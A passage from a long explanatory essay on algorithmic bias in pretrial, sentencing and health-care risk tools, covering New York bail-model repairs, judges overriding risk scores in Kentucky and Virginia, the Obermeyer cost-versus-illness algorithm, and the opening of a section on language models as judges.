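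A correction should subtract only the gap between defendants with the same misconduct potential. In the New York data as a whole, 33.2 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had a prior felony conviction. Some of this difference may reflect a real difference in risk. More common methods subtract all of it, and Arnold and colleagues point out that these methods generally fail to make scores equal for people who would behave alike.

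With the weights held fixed, the adjustment lowers every Black defendant's score in the example by the same 1.9 points. It can't distinguish those whose records are longer because of heavy policing, so a Black defendant from a quiet suburb gets the same reduction as one from a street that police patrol constantly. It also requires the court to enter each defendant's race, which might itself break US discrimination law.

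In a second version, the researchers leave the inputs unchanged and choose weights that make the contributions add up to zero. If race is not an input, they need data on race only while fitting the model. A third version subtracts the average gap from the scores of Black defendants. The three methods had similar accuracy.

### What the repair costs

The repaired model had no gap in scores at equal misconduct potential, and its mean squared error was 12.1 percent lower than the conventional model's. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch". That is true relative to the conventional model, but the comparison combines two changes.

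One change corrects for selective labels. The conventional model learned only from released defendants, whereas the new one used the extrapolation to estimate how each input relates to misconduct among all defendants. This change alone reduced the error by about 12.5 percent and hardly affected the racial gap. Removing the gap then raised the error by about half a percent, leaving it 12.1 percent below the starting point. A court that cared only about accuracy would therefore gain very little by leaving the gap in place.

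The conventional model was also a weak benchmark, hardly more accurate across the whole population than giving every defendant the same score. Its mean squared error was 0.24. If about 39 percent of defendants have misconduct potential, as the earlier estimates imply, a model that gave everyone a score of 39 percent would have an error of 0.39 × 0.61, which is also about 0.24.

The repair also makes calibration more unequal, which squared error doesn't show. The conventional model gave white defendants an average score of 31.1 percent and Black defendants 34.1 percent, while the team had earlier estimated their misconduct potential at 34.6 and 43.6 percent. The model was therefore already understating risk more for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the repair increases this difference by lowering Black defendants' scores.

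As in Broward County, calibration conflicts with giving equal average scores to people who will behave alike. Arnold and his co-authors acknowledge that a model that meets their definition of fairness will generally fail at least one other definition. Corbett-Davies and Goel would probably object that some of the gap among defendants with equal misconduct potential would exist even if every risk estimate were exactly right. Their objection is strongest if the 9-point difference in misconduct potential is real, and much weaker if that difference largely reflects policing.

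### Changing the weights instead

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, propose a different fix. They distinguish the direct effect of race, when race is an input, from its proxy effect, when other inputs get extra weight because they indicate race. Deleting the proxies is impractical here too, because nearly all the inputs in these tools are correlated with race.

One of the paper's two solutions, called "colorblinding" the inputs, trains the model with race included and then gives every defendant the same value for race, like the repair in the Malaysian example. The other trains the model on white defendants only and applies the resulting weights to everyone. Race cannot influence those weights because everyone in the training data is white. Both methods can score a defendant without data on that person's race.

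When they tested the methods on New York data, both led to substantially fewer detentions of Black defendants than commonly used algorithms did. However, the methods change only the weights, not the inputs. Suppose that 0.03 of the 0.15 felony weight in the earlier example is there only because convictions are correlated with race. Removing this proxy effect reduces the weight to 0.12 and the contribution to the gap from 1.5 points to 1.2. Arnold and his colleagues would also remove the remaining 1.2 points, which come from the difference in convictions itself.

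The choice between these repairs depends partly on whether a conviction is equally good evidence about Black and white defendants. If it is, removing the proxy effect may be enough. But if Black defendants are convicted for conduct that goes unpunished in white defendants, the record itself needs correcting.

### People whom no judge releases

All three New York studies of equally risky defendants extrapolate to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The real judges released about 72 percent of defendants on average, and some released 85 percent or more. Suppose a judge releases 85 out of 100 people, and 34 percent of them, or 29 people, miss court or are rearrested. If released, the other 15 might all have behaved well or all have behaved badly, so misconduct potential could be anywhere from 29 to 44 percent. The extrapolation gives a single number in this range by assuming that the trend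 across judges continues.

The trend might bend near the end because the last few defendants may be unusually dangerous, so Arnold and colleagues tried several curves. The racial gap in the conventional model's scores ranged only from 2.4 to 2.7 points. In the model corrected for selective labels, the gap before repair was 2.1 points with a straight line and 4.2 with a quadratic curve. It therefore seems fairly certain that a gap exists, but its size is less certain. Selective labels may also matter less here than one would expect, because the tree model's gap in the 2021 paper was only 1.2 points lower when calculated from released defendants alone. The repair did not depend on the extrapolation, since it left a gap of just 0.2 points when the researchers built it from released defendants alone.

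The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. Bail could violate this assumption because a defendant who has paid money to the court has a reason to return to get it back. People released by a judge who often sets bail may therefore behave better than they would under a judge who rarely does.

The extrapolation casts doubt on the claim that models outperform judges. For defendants who stayed in jail, the conventional model's average scores imply a misconduct risk of about 39 percent based on their files, while the extrapolated averages imply about 63 percent. If both figures are roughly right, hearings give judges a lot of information that is not in the files, and a simulation that ignores this will overstate the benefit of replacing judges with models.

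The figures for the 2021 tree model also suggest caution about the size of the gains. At about the judges' release rate, it would have released roughly 22 people with misconduct potential per 100 defendants, about as many as the judges did. That is hard to reconcile with a 24.7 percent fall in failures to appear. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Kleinberg's study predicted only missed court dates, and the calculations here use rounded estimates from slightly different samples.

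### Missed hearings and rearrests

Measuring misconduct partly by rearrest raises the same problem as in COMPAS. If police are more likely to catch Black defendants, some people whom the method treats as equally risky are equally likely to be arrested but not equally likely to reoffend. Arnold and colleagues accept that overpolicing and other discrimination may have contributed to differences in measured risk, but they hold those influences fixed to isolate the effect of the release decision.

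In an extreme case where Black and white defendants would in fact have misbehaved equally often, different behaviour could explain none of the raw racial gap in releases. Discrimination would then be 6.8 points instead of 4.2 for judges, and 10.4 points instead of 7.9 for the tree model. If police instead miss more offences by Black defendants, as they may for some violent crimes, the true figures would probably be lower than the published ones.

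Missed court dates offer a partial check, because the court records them and police patrols have little influence on them. When the 2024 paper repeated its analysis separately for each outcome, the racial gap in scores at equal potential was 1.1 points for missed court dates and 2.4 points for rearrest. The sizes are hard to compare because the two outcomes may not be equally common, but a gap remained even when the target excluded rearrest.

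The choice also matters legally. According to the digest of Kleinberg's study, risk of failing to appear was the only legal basis for these decisions in New York City's non-felony cases. A model that predicts rearrest could therefore lead to people being jailed for a reason the judge was not allowed to consider.

### Which defendants need a score

Since 2003, New York judges have had a tool that predicts whether defendants will fail to appear in court, and the city replaced the original in November 2019. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, from the New York City Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, describes the new version, which scores defendants on a 25-point scale using eight factors. The tool's creators projected that it would recommend release without conditions for 86.7 percent of Black defendants, 89.7 percent of Hispanic defendants and 90.7 percent of white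 defendants. These rates do not compare defendants with the same misconduct potential.

A high release rate limits the harm from a racial gap, since fewer people of any race go to jail, but reducing detention by risk score alone does not necessarily narrow the gap. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019) used data on more than 175,000 New York City defendants to compare ways of using risk assessment. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study Finds Algorithms Used Appropriately Can Reduce Racial Disparities* reports that a rule based purely on risk would have detained 22 percent of Black, 16 percent of Latino and 10 percent of white defendants. That rule would have jailed fewer people than existing practice did, but with a wider racial disparity.

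The researchers preferred a rule that considered the charge first. Judges would release everyone accused of a misdemeanour or non-violent felony, except in domestic violence cases, and use scores only for the rest. This would have halved detention and brought the detention rate to 13 percent for both Black and white defendants. In April 2019, state lawmakers similarly required judges to release defendants without bail in almost all cases involving misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, although they later reversed parts of the law.

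## Kentucky and Virginia judges who could overrule the score

In most courts that use risk scores, a judge still makes the decision. Kentucky and Virginia both gave judges a standard score and a recommendation, and judges in both states often went against the recommendation. In Kentucky, this led to a wider racial gap than the recommendations alone would have produced, mainly because judges with more Black defendants followed them less. In Virginia, judges kept many young defendants out of prison despite their high scores. In one study of bail, only about one in ten judges improved on the score when they overruled it.

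### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. By 2011 the tool was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, and an earlier failure to appear, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two each. Someone with all four scored 13, the top of the moderate range (6 to 13). Having no verified means of support as well raised the score to 14, which counted as high risk.

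A pretrial officer, who was a court employee, calculated the score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the arrest. The judge heard the risk level and other facts about the case, then decided on bail within a few minutes. Until 2011, the officer and the judge did not have to discuss the risk level.

Kentucky's House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The state's jail and prison population had grown by 45 percent in ten years, and legislators were worried about the cost (Albright 2019, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*). Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, but Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

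The legislators were asking for a big change. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 percent of cases.

Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said.

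The law had less effect on how many people got out of jail. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which summarises a report by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), puts the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants at 63 percent before the law and 67 percent after it. That is about a ninth of the 37-point increase that would have occurred if judges had followed every recommendation. Many of the people whom judges now spared bail would presumably have paid it anyway, which would explain why a 13-point change in bail decisions raised the release rate by only 4 points. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of these defendants, overruling the recommendation nearly two times out of three.

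### Why a recommendation mattered at all

The recommendations changed decisions even though judges resisted them. Albright studied about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring formula stayed the same. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. After the law, those with 13 points were released without money bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those with 14. The difference was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, since judges were told "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and defendants with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are an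 increase of roughly 40 percent, because only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points were released without money bail. Adjusting for the fifth of cases in which judges had not been considering the risk level before the law lowers the estimate to between 30 and 40 percent.

Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the decision looks like a mistake, but if the judge keeps the same person in jail, nobody can find out whether that was a mistake.

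Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct if released, and the judge rates the criticism that would follow at 10 on some scale. The expected penalty for release is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Suppose also that money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge rates at 3, so the expected penalty for bail is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The judge will set bail. If the judge can say that the legislature recommended release, the criticism might be only 7. The expected penalty for release then falls to 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, making release the better choice for the judge even though the defendant's risk hasn't changed.

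The most obvious cases support this explanation. Judges hardly needed a score to see that people with only a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors were low risk, yet the share of them released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Judges elsewhere describe the same reasoning. Sino Esthappan, a graduate student at Northwestern University, interviewed 27 judges in four criminal courts in 2022 and 2023 and watched 50 hours of bond hearings. Feiner reports in *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* that the judges often deferred to scores in cases they saw as products of poverty or addiction. They were warier of low scores in rape and domestic violence cases, partly because they thought the tools misjudged such cases and partly because their own reputations were at stake. Some used scores to defend unpopular decisions. If judges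 choose when to follow a score, giving them all the same score won't make their decisions alike.

### The same score in different counties

Albright also compared Black and white defendants in about 142,000 Kentucky cases, an analysis that the 2025 version of the study leaves out of its main text. Before the law, judges granted release without money bail to about 31 percent of white defendants and 30 percent of Black defendants. Among defendants with low or moderate scores, the recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

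Black defendants had higher scores on average, so Albright estimated that the recommendations would have left a racial gap of 3.3 points even if judges had followed every one. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points. In this case, applying the rule uniformly would have been better for both groups, and more equal, than the mix of rule and discretion that judges used.

Most of the racial difference came from which judges followed the recommendations. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30 percent are. Among the 114 judges with enough cases to compare, a judge whose caseload had a Black share 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 points less. After Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically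 significant. Stevenson had similarly found that differences between courts could explain the change in racial disparities.

An invented example shows how this can happen even if no judge treats anyone differently because of race. One county has 95 white and 5 Black defendants, all with low scores, and its judge follows the recommendation to release them without money bail 60 percent of the time. Another has 60 white and 40 Black defendants with the same scores, and its judge follows the recommendation 30 percent of the time. Across both counties, 75 of the 155 white defendants (57 + 18) are released without money bail, or 48 percent, compared with 15 of the 45 Black defendants (3 + 12), or 33 percent. The county is a proxy for race in this example, even though it isn't an input to the score.

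It is unclear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. Albright checked whether the judges' experience, their race, contested elections or local crime rates could explain it. The relationship stayed about as strong, but it lost statistical significance once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural. Perhaps city judges are less responsive to new laws. Albright suggests that judges, who are elected in Kentucky, expect a recommendation to give them less political cover in racially mixed places.

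Some judges may also have treated Black and white defendants differently. Albright's 2019 slides covered 383,080 bail decisions that 563 judges made about male defendants. Differences between judges explained most of the new racial gap among low-risk defendants, but a gap among moderate-risk defendants remained even when comparing decisions by the same judge in the same month. The later analysis found a much smaller unexplained gap, so the evidence that individual judges discriminated is weaker than the evidence for differences between counties.

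But which explanation is right may not matter much to a Black defendant in Kentucky. The law was supposed to give people with the same risk level the same starting point, but its benefits went disproportionately to white defendants.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and needed to stop its prisons from filling up. In the early 2000s its courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. For people who scored below a cut-off, the sentencing guidelines recommended a punishment other than jail or prison. The state also introduced a score for sex offenders, which raised the top of the recommended sentencing range for those at higher risk. Judges could depart from the recommendations in both kinds of case.

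*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people with nearly the same risk who scored just above and just below the cut-offs.

| Offenders compared | Difference in chance of incarceration | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent, just below the cut-off for diversion | 6 points lower | about 23% shorter |
| Sex offenders, just above the cut-off for a longer range | 6 points higher | 34% longer |

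These effects are substantial for a difference of about one point on a checklist. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders who weren't eligible for a score as a control group. For nonviolent offenders, the average sentence and the chance of incarceration stayed the same. Judges gave less time to people with low scores and more to people with high scores, and the two roughly cancelled out. If that had put more of the likely reoffenders in prison, reoffending should have fallen, but there was no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

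One possible reason is that reoffending is very hard to predict. Stevenson and Doleac built a model to see whether a better tool would have helped, and even under ideal conditions its predictions explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. The seemingly poor predictions of the judges in Essex County, New Jersey, explained about 4 percent. The figures come from different people and periods, so they don't show that judges predict better than models, but they suggest that a low figure is partly due to the difficulty of the task. The Virginia tool could still sort many defendants into higher and lower risk groups, though it is uncertain how much of that the judges already knew.

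The sex offender score could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences for sex offenders became shorter on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political protection, much as Kentucky's recommendation did. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes featured in political attack ads in the 1980s.

### Leniency for the young

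Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants in Virginia had much higher scores than older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentence length by 53 percent. Because judges overruled some recommendations, the actual increases were 4 points and 12 percent.

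These departures were not prediction errors. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. The score measured only the chance of another offence, so a judge could agree that a teenager was likely to reoffend and still think prison was the wrong sentence.

This is a problem for simulations that treat every release of a high-risk person as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac argue that these simulations may have overestimated how badly judges predict, and therefore how much a model could improve on them. Their point applies most directly to sentencing, where blame is supposed to matter, though they expect judges are also reluctant to jail young people before trial.

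A legislature could be lenient towards young defendants without relying on judges' discretion, by reducing the weight on age or applying a more generous cut-off to everyone under 23. Every young defendant would then benefit, whoever the judge was, but the score would be less accurate. Leaving leniency to judges hides this choice between leniency and accuracy, and makes a young person's sentence depend on who hears the case.

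The results by race are less favourable to the judges. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across Virginia, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where judges seemed to respond most to the score, partly because Black defendants had higher scores. Judges were also more likely to be lenient with a white defendant who had a high score than with a Black defendant who had the same score. The simulations suggest that full compliance with the tool might have increased racial disparities slightly.

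### Judges who improve on a score

Judges can know things that a score leaves out, which is the best argument for letting them overrule it. Some judges Esthappan interviewed thought risk tools gave too little weight to a long juvenile record or certain gun charges, and that a man accused of beating his partner could be dangerous even without a criminal history. If they are right, overruling a low score in such cases could prevent serious harm.

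The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang have tried to measure whether judges use this kind of knowledge well in bail decisions. Their test compares each judge's decisions with what the algorithm would have done if it had released the same number of people. Suppose a judge and the algorithm would each release 80 of 100 defendants, but the judge jails 10 whom the algorithm would release and releases 10 whom it would jail. If 4 of the 10 whom the judge released go on to miss court or get arrested, and only 2 of the 10 whom the judge jailed would have done so if released, the judge's overrides have added two cases of misconduct. If those numbers are reversed, the overrides have prevented two.

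Nobody can observe what the people in jail would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, as in the New York studies.

They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to dramatic events. Albright cites another finding by the same three economists, that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

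That kind of reaction is noise, and other studies have found stranger examples. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe how Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win, with a larger effect among judges who had studied there. A score can't remove such influences if judges are free to ignore it.

These results favour much tighter limits on overrides in bail cases if the aim is to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. They are less informative about judges with other aims. For example, a judge who releases a high-risk teenager because jail would do the teenager lasting damage will seem to perform poorly in this test. The results also don't show that courts should abolish overrides, because that would stop the one judge in ten who was right more often than the algorithm from overruling it.

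A court could in principle identify those judges from their records and give them more freedom. That would require many cases per judge, and telling the other nine that their judgment counts for less would be awkward. A more modest step would be to require a specific written reason for every override and later tell the judge what happened to the people he or she released. Judges could satisfy Kentucky's rule with two words on the telephone, which left almost no record to learn from. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk scores can achieve reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommendations.

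### Release without a judge

Kentucky has also tried taking the decision away from judges in minor cases. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a program that automatically released people without bail after arrests for low-level offences. The program reduced the total time people spent in detention by 43 percent. The share who missed court rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the share rearrested before trial rose by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests could be due to chance.

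Whether that trade is good depends on how one weighs a missed hearing against days in jail. The program clearly changed what happened to defendants, whereas the 2011 recommendations raised the release rate by only 4 points. The programs covered different people, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable. Judges in one county also couldn't overrule the program more often than judges in another.

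Discretion may have moved elsewhere, however. In Kentucky the police choose the initial charge, and no prosecutor reviews it before the bail decision. If eligibility for automatic release depends on the charge, an officer who picks a more serious one can keep a person out of the program. Ludwig and Mullainathan raise a similar concern about sentencing guidelines, which may have shifted power from judges to the prosecutors who decide what to charge and which plea bargains to offer.

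## A health algorithm that predicted cost in place of illness

US health systems have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra medical help. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated the predicted cost as a measure of how much care the patient would need. But they spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

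Researchers who suspect that arrests are a poor measure of crime, as in Broward County, usually have no better record of crime to compare them with. In this medical case, the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, as well as medical records showing how ill the patients were, so they could check the target against those records.

### Who got extra help

High-risk care management programs give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide who gets one. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

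*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the tool as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum sells.

The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the program. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

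At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

### Equal costs and unequal illness

In a hypothetical example, a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, and each patient's cost stays the same from year to year.

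| Chronic conditions | Cost of a white patient | Cost of a Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,400 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,600 |

A model that has last year's costs as an input can predict this year's exactly. If the program accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, white patients qualify with four conditions and Black patients need five. This happens even if race is not an input, because last year's costs already reflect the lower spending on Black patients.

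At the hospital, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They still cost more on average ($8,442 compared with $7,540) because they were much sicker. Cost did rise with illness, which helps explain why it looked like a reasonable measure of need, but Black patients had 58 percent more conditions and cost only 12 percent more.

All these patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to get transport or time off work, that some Black patients distrust the health system, and that doctors may treat them differently. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some of them got care later than they should have.

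*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar pattern beyond a single hospital, in national survey data from 2015 and 2016. Among the people with the highest spending, Black people had slightly higher costs than white people but were considerably sicker.

### Why an ordinary audit would have missed it

The algorithm did well at predicting costs, which it was trained to do. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore roughly calibrated by race for cost, though not for illness.

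UnitedHealth defended the product by saying the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do" (Star Tribune). That was true, but hospitals were using the scores to decide who needed help. New York's insurance and health regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

The concern with the Malaysian sentencing tool was proxies among its inputs, but in the health algorithm the target itself was a proxy. Cost stood in for illness, so predictions were judged correct by how well they matched cost. The more accurately the algorithm predicted cost, the more closely it reproduced the difference in spending. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes this kind of bias as harder to detect than others.

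### Changing the target

The study's best-known result is that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation behind this figure replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill.

A real model couldn't be expected to achieve this. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when the score is calculated. It also moved only Black patients up, although some white patients below the cut-off were presumably very ill too.

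A second experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models without race that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients who scored above the 97th percentile on each model. Avoidable costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
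|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. Those patients also accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which would matter if the program's only purpose were to find expensive patients. But the researchers point out that these programs mainly work by preventing medical crises, and the two models performed almost equally on avoidable costs. All three targets also depend on the assumption that the sickest or most expensive patients benefit most from extra help, which the study did not test.

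The developer could not have settled this choice by making the algorithm more consistent or more accurate. Each of the three models applied the same rule to every patient and was the best of the three at finding what it was trained to find.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Enrolling the same number of people with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 percent.

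### What the developer did

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and got the same result. The developer found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The developer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the same patients, inputs and training procedure, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to build on this in a later version of the product.

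The rest of the industry seems to have moved more slowly. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that many companies still described cost predictions as predictions of "health needs". He proposed that public health programs pay only for algorithms whose developers state exactly what they predict, and that those predictions be tested on independent data. Buyers could then check a product without seeing its formula.

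### Whether the inputs matter too

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, from Chicago Booth's Center for Applied AI, advises developers to define the ideal target before they work with any data. In a passage quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), it argues that a model with a biased target will be biased "*regardless* of the input variables you include".

That is probably too strong. In the invented example, the model could be given only the number of conditions, without last year's costs. If equal numbers of Black and white patients have four conditions, it will then predict $7,200 for all of them, the average of $8,000 and $6,400. Equally ill people now get the same score, although the target is still cost.

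This model would score worse in an audit against cost, because it overestimates the cost of a Black patient with four conditions by $800 and underestimates the cost of a white patient with four conditions by the same amount. Agreement with the selection panel was a misleading test at St George's for a similar reason.

Research on real data supports the same conclusion. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained models to predict future cost from data that Obermeyer's team had released. They found that leaving out some inputs could make the models both fairer and better at identifying need. Their work on arrests had also shown that leaving out inputs could improve a tool with a flawed target. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that a biased target did more harm in datasets whose inputs strongly indicated people's group. In datasets whose inputs were weak proxies for group,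 including one from COMPAS, even a heavily biased target did not significantly change the study's fairness measure.

However, removing inputs may not be enough. Uncomplicated diabetes appeared in 22 percent of Black patients' yearly records at the hospital, compared with 8 percent of white patients' records. If health systems underspend on Black patients with diabetes, a model that predicts cost will give diabetes too little weight, which will affect Black patients more often.

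### A cost model with no measurable gap

The most direct challenge comes from Milliman, an actuarial firm that sells its own cost-predicting models. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) applied two of these models to people on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. They compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of white patients of similar ages. Among patients in the top 3 percent of one model's scores, white patients averaged 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients averaged 21.5.

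Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoided bias partly because they did not use past costs and made little use of past procedures. This explanation fits the invented example, and so does their finding that one model slightly overestimated Black patients' costs and underestimated white patients'. But they did not test a version that included past costs. Another possible explanation is that their data contained little bias for a cost model to learn. The Black patients had about the same number of recorded conditions as the white patients (9.4 and 9.3) but cost 7 percent more, so by this measure Medicare wasn't spending less on equally ill Black patients.

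Milliman was also testing its own product. The company counted only conditions that appeared in insurance claims, so a person who never saw a doctor would have none on record, however ill they were. Rode and Leida acknowledge that undiagnosed illness could be another source of bias.

The same objection applies, to a lesser extent, to the target that Obermeyer's team preferred, because diagnoses also depend partly on who gets care. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a person with diabetes. Its scores underestimated the true risk of diabetes in every racial group, but especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to get a diagnosis. If doctors at the hospital had missed more illness in Black patients than in white patients, the real gap at equal scores would have been larger than 26 percent. The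 blood tests and blood pressure readings give some protection against this error, but only for patients who were tested.

### Recent work on choosing targets

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect a bad target before anyone uses the model. The method estimates how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group. If a target picks out similar people in both groups, the estimates should be close. In a sample of 1,024 patients from the health-cost case, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by nearly 40 percent when the target was total cost, but did not differ significantly when the target was chronic conditions.

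This method would have pointed the developer to the better target, but the researchers already knew which target was better. It also measures only whether the selected people are alike, so a target that missed the same serious illness in both groups could still do well.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than an outcome it should not predict. In one example, an admissions model passed the test for gender, but the test could not establish that the model predicted success better than it predicted race. The auditor has to choose the unintended outcome in advance. If the auditor chose race, a health-cost model might well pass because it predicts illness better than race, even though its fault is that it predicts cost.

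Developers may also increasingly leave such choices to AI. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether 11 language models would account for the effect of past decisions when writing code for risk models, in one case using synthetic data from Obermeyer's study. Patients already in a care program may cost less because the program helped them, so a model trained on their records could underestimate the needs of similar patients who are not in it. Without guidance, the newer language models accounted for this in only 3 of 150 responses about health care. When the prompt explained how the program could affect costs, nearly all of them did.

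In this dataset the omission would probably have made little difference, since fewer than 1 percent of the records came from enrolled patients. The experiment also used cost as the outcome, so it does not show whether the language models would have questioned that choice. Human analysts may not question it either. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which 92 percent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

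## Experiments with language models as judges

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a case file and write a ruling. In two experiments, OpenAI's models followed the law more closely than US federal judges did. It is less clear whether language models apply the same criteria to every case. Their answers can change when someone repeats a question, rewords it or argues one side better, and two models can give opposite advice on the same facts.

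A risk score depends on a short list of inputs, such as age and prior convictions, whereas a language model's input is the whole text of a case, including the lawyers' wording. Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same text could treat similar cases differently, because lawyers rarely describe them in the same words.

### A war crimes appeal

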